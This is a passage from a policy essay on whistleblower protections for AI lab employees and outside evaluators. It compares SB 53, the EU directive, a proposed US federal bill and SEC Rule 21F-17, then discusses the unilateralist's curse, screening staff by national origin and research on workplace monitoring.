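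People with a professional connection to a model's developer can report to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's encrypted *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who report through a company's own channel or, as a last resort, go public, for example when they have good reason to believe the danger is imminent.

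A private conversation with an outside evaluator is none of these. However, the directive lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel, so a report to an evaluator would count if the lab had hired that evaluator to run the channel.

The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer for someone else's report. SB 53 does not, and LawAI considers this gap a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. An employee may stay silent to protect a partner's job, so personal ties can suppress warnings as well as cause leaks.

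The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people at the company with authority to act. Their reports could concern security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties. Employees who win a retaliation case would get their jobs back and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive those rights.

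The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups backed the bill, but Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no action since the day Grassley introduced it and it was referred to a Senate committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

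Outside evaluators are missing from the federal bill too, just as their role is growing. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor's staff might count as contractors under Grassley's bill, and could then report their findings to Congress. A lab employee who wanted to correct what her company had told the auditor would have to go to a manager or the government first.

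### How financial regulators keep a channel open

Banks are subject to a different rule, the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Since 2011, it has barred anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule restricts the company directly, so the SEC can act before any employee has lost a job.

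In 2015, in its first case under the rule, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over its severance agreements, so staying private does not exempt a lab from the rule.

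Whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from approaching regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Even if the complaint was correct, the SEC's whistleblower rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. An evaluator could tell the SEC that her lab had misled investors about a dangerous model, but the rule would not help her if the lab had ignored the danger without telling investors anything false.

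| Rule | Who it covers | What they can report | Protected recipients | Does telling an outside evaluator count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Employees who deal with critical safety risks; other employees for breaches of law | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | No |
| EU directive, in force for the AI Act | Employees, contractors and suppliers with contracts under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's channel, authorities, the public as a last resort | Only if the evaluator runs the company's channel |
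| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC | No |

### A right to warn, and the case for silence

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more than any of these laws gives. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Six of the signatories stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

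1. Never enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish critics by taking away money they have already earned.
2. Set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

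The laws leave out one recipient included in the second and third demands, an "independent organization with relevant expertise". An evaluator like METR would fit. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they argued, employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public.

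One argument for restricting disclosure is that it can't be undone. An employee may misjudge the danger, or tell an organisation that protects its files badly. Attackers can also use a finding about biological weapons that they read in a newspaper. If the law protected disclosure to any independent group, someone who wanted to help a rival or a foreign government could leak to a sympathetic group and call it a warning.

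There is also a problem with letting many people decide separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named it the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits decides for everybody. Suppose that disclosure would do more harm than good, and that each of the 20 people on the list has a 5% chance of believing the opposite and acting on it:

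1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A group of sensible people would probably leak the finding even though each is right 95% of the time, because one mistake is enough. But the same reasoning supports a long list of people with access when silence is the mistake. If the lab is hiding a real danger and each person has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 people will do so. With only the four executives on the list, the chance is 34%.

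A confidential channel to a competent outsider eases this conflict, because an employee can warn someone without deciding alone whether to inform the public. The outsider has to be able to keep a secret, understand the result and make the lab respond. A state attorney general has legal powers but may not have a virologist to interpret the result. An evaluator may have that expertise, but under current law an employee who contacts an evaluator without permission risks her job.

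### Suspicion by origin

Labs that worry about loyalty to a country may be tempted to watch staff from that country. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the best-documented warning of what can follow. It was meant to counter economic espionage by China, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or affiliations on grant forms.

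The Justice Department published no complete list of China Initiative cases, so reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled one in 2021. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. The conviction figure understates the initiative's accuracy, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach of the courts. Several of the cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of MIT.

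When the department ended the initiative, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said genuine security concerns had driven its cases. But he conceded that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. Most still wanted to contribute to American science.

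The researchers also used the affiliations on published papers to track scientists' moves, and found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were leaving the United States for China. These results are correlational. The increase began before 2018, China was offering scientists better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted careers everywhere. Scientists who were afraid may also have been more likely to answer the survey, and those who consider leaving may not leave.

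A study by Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) comes closer to isolating a cause. It examined the investigations of foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, began at about the same time. American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive afterwards than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. This comparison removes much of the effect of the pandemic and of general trends in science, but not the effect of other tensions between the US and China.

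Frontier labs would have a lot to lose from a similar campaign. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 earned their first degree in China, slightly more than earned it in the United States.

But foreign intelligence services do use national and family ties. Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, approached aviation experts with invitations to speak at Chinese universities. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. One of his recruits, Ji Chaoqun, sent background reports on eight people in the United States whom the ministry might approach, all of them naturalised citizens born in China or Taiwan. Alexander Ma, a former CIA officer who spied for China, admitted that Chinese intelligence had used him to reach a relative who had also worked for the CIA.

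These cases are much better evidence of whom intelligence services approach than of who agrees to help them. The GE Aviation engineer whom Xu invited to Nanjing was an immigrant from China. He worked with the FBI after its agents contacted him, and his messages helped draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu. A lab that treated such an engineer as a suspect from the start might lose its best witness.

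Screening staff by national origin also has the same base-rate problem as any other screen, because almost everyone it flagged would be innocent. American employment law generally forbids treating staff differently because of their national origin. A lab can instead require everyone to report approaches from foreign officials, and privately brief the employees a foreign intelligence service is most likely to contact on what an approach looks like and whom to call. This uses the same evidence about recruitment but treats the employee as a possible target who may need help, for instance if someone threatens her parents abroad.

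### Does watching people make them more loyal?

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) found in *Stripped of Agency* that monitoring can encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. They first surveyed just over 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property and stealing equipment. This is a correlation, and the misconduct could have led to the monitoring, since a company with a lot of theft has good reason to install cameras.

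The researchers then ran an experiment in which about 200 people did a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat. They told a randomly chosen half that they would work under electronic surveillance, and the monitored half cheated more than the other half. Because the assignment was random, the monitoring probably caused the difference. The monitored people also felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

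Cheating on a short task differs greatly from leaking a secret, and evidence from real workplaces is mixed. A meta-analysis by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of only 0.09 between electronic monitoring and misbehaviour at work, which means monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation in misbehaviour between people. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because the same waiters changed their behaviour.

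The software looked for suspicious entries in the restaurant's till, which a waiter who steals usually has to make. Monitoring who copies model weights is similar, because it records the act itself and leaves most employees alone. Reading everyone's messages in case someone mentions a test result is more like the surveillance in Thiel's experiment, and it misses the conversation in the park.

*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, argues that employers rely too heavily on restrictions and should also give staff reasons to protect the organisation. The researchers focused on perceived organisational support, meaning how far employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their well-being. In a small survey of organisations with insider-threat programs, those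 that reported more support also reported less misconduct by insiders.

That finding is correlational too. Well-run organisations may be better at both, and staff who feel badly treated after being caught breaking a rule will report less support. The finding also fits disgruntled insiders better than those with divided loyalties. The evaluator with a friend at the hospital already likes her job, and no study has tested whether more support from her employer would make her less likely to call him. Support might help less directly, by persuading her that the lab will take her concern seriously if she raises it there, or treat her fairly if she admits she said too much.

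SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. They must send monthly updates to an employee who files a report and show the reports to the company's directors every quarter. But LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. Software that records keystrokes and screens would make it easy to identify the sender. A lab could reduce the problem by having an outside firm run the channel and by keeping it off monitored devices. An employee who still expects the lab to identify her may prefer to tell a friend outside the lab, because it can't monitor his phone.
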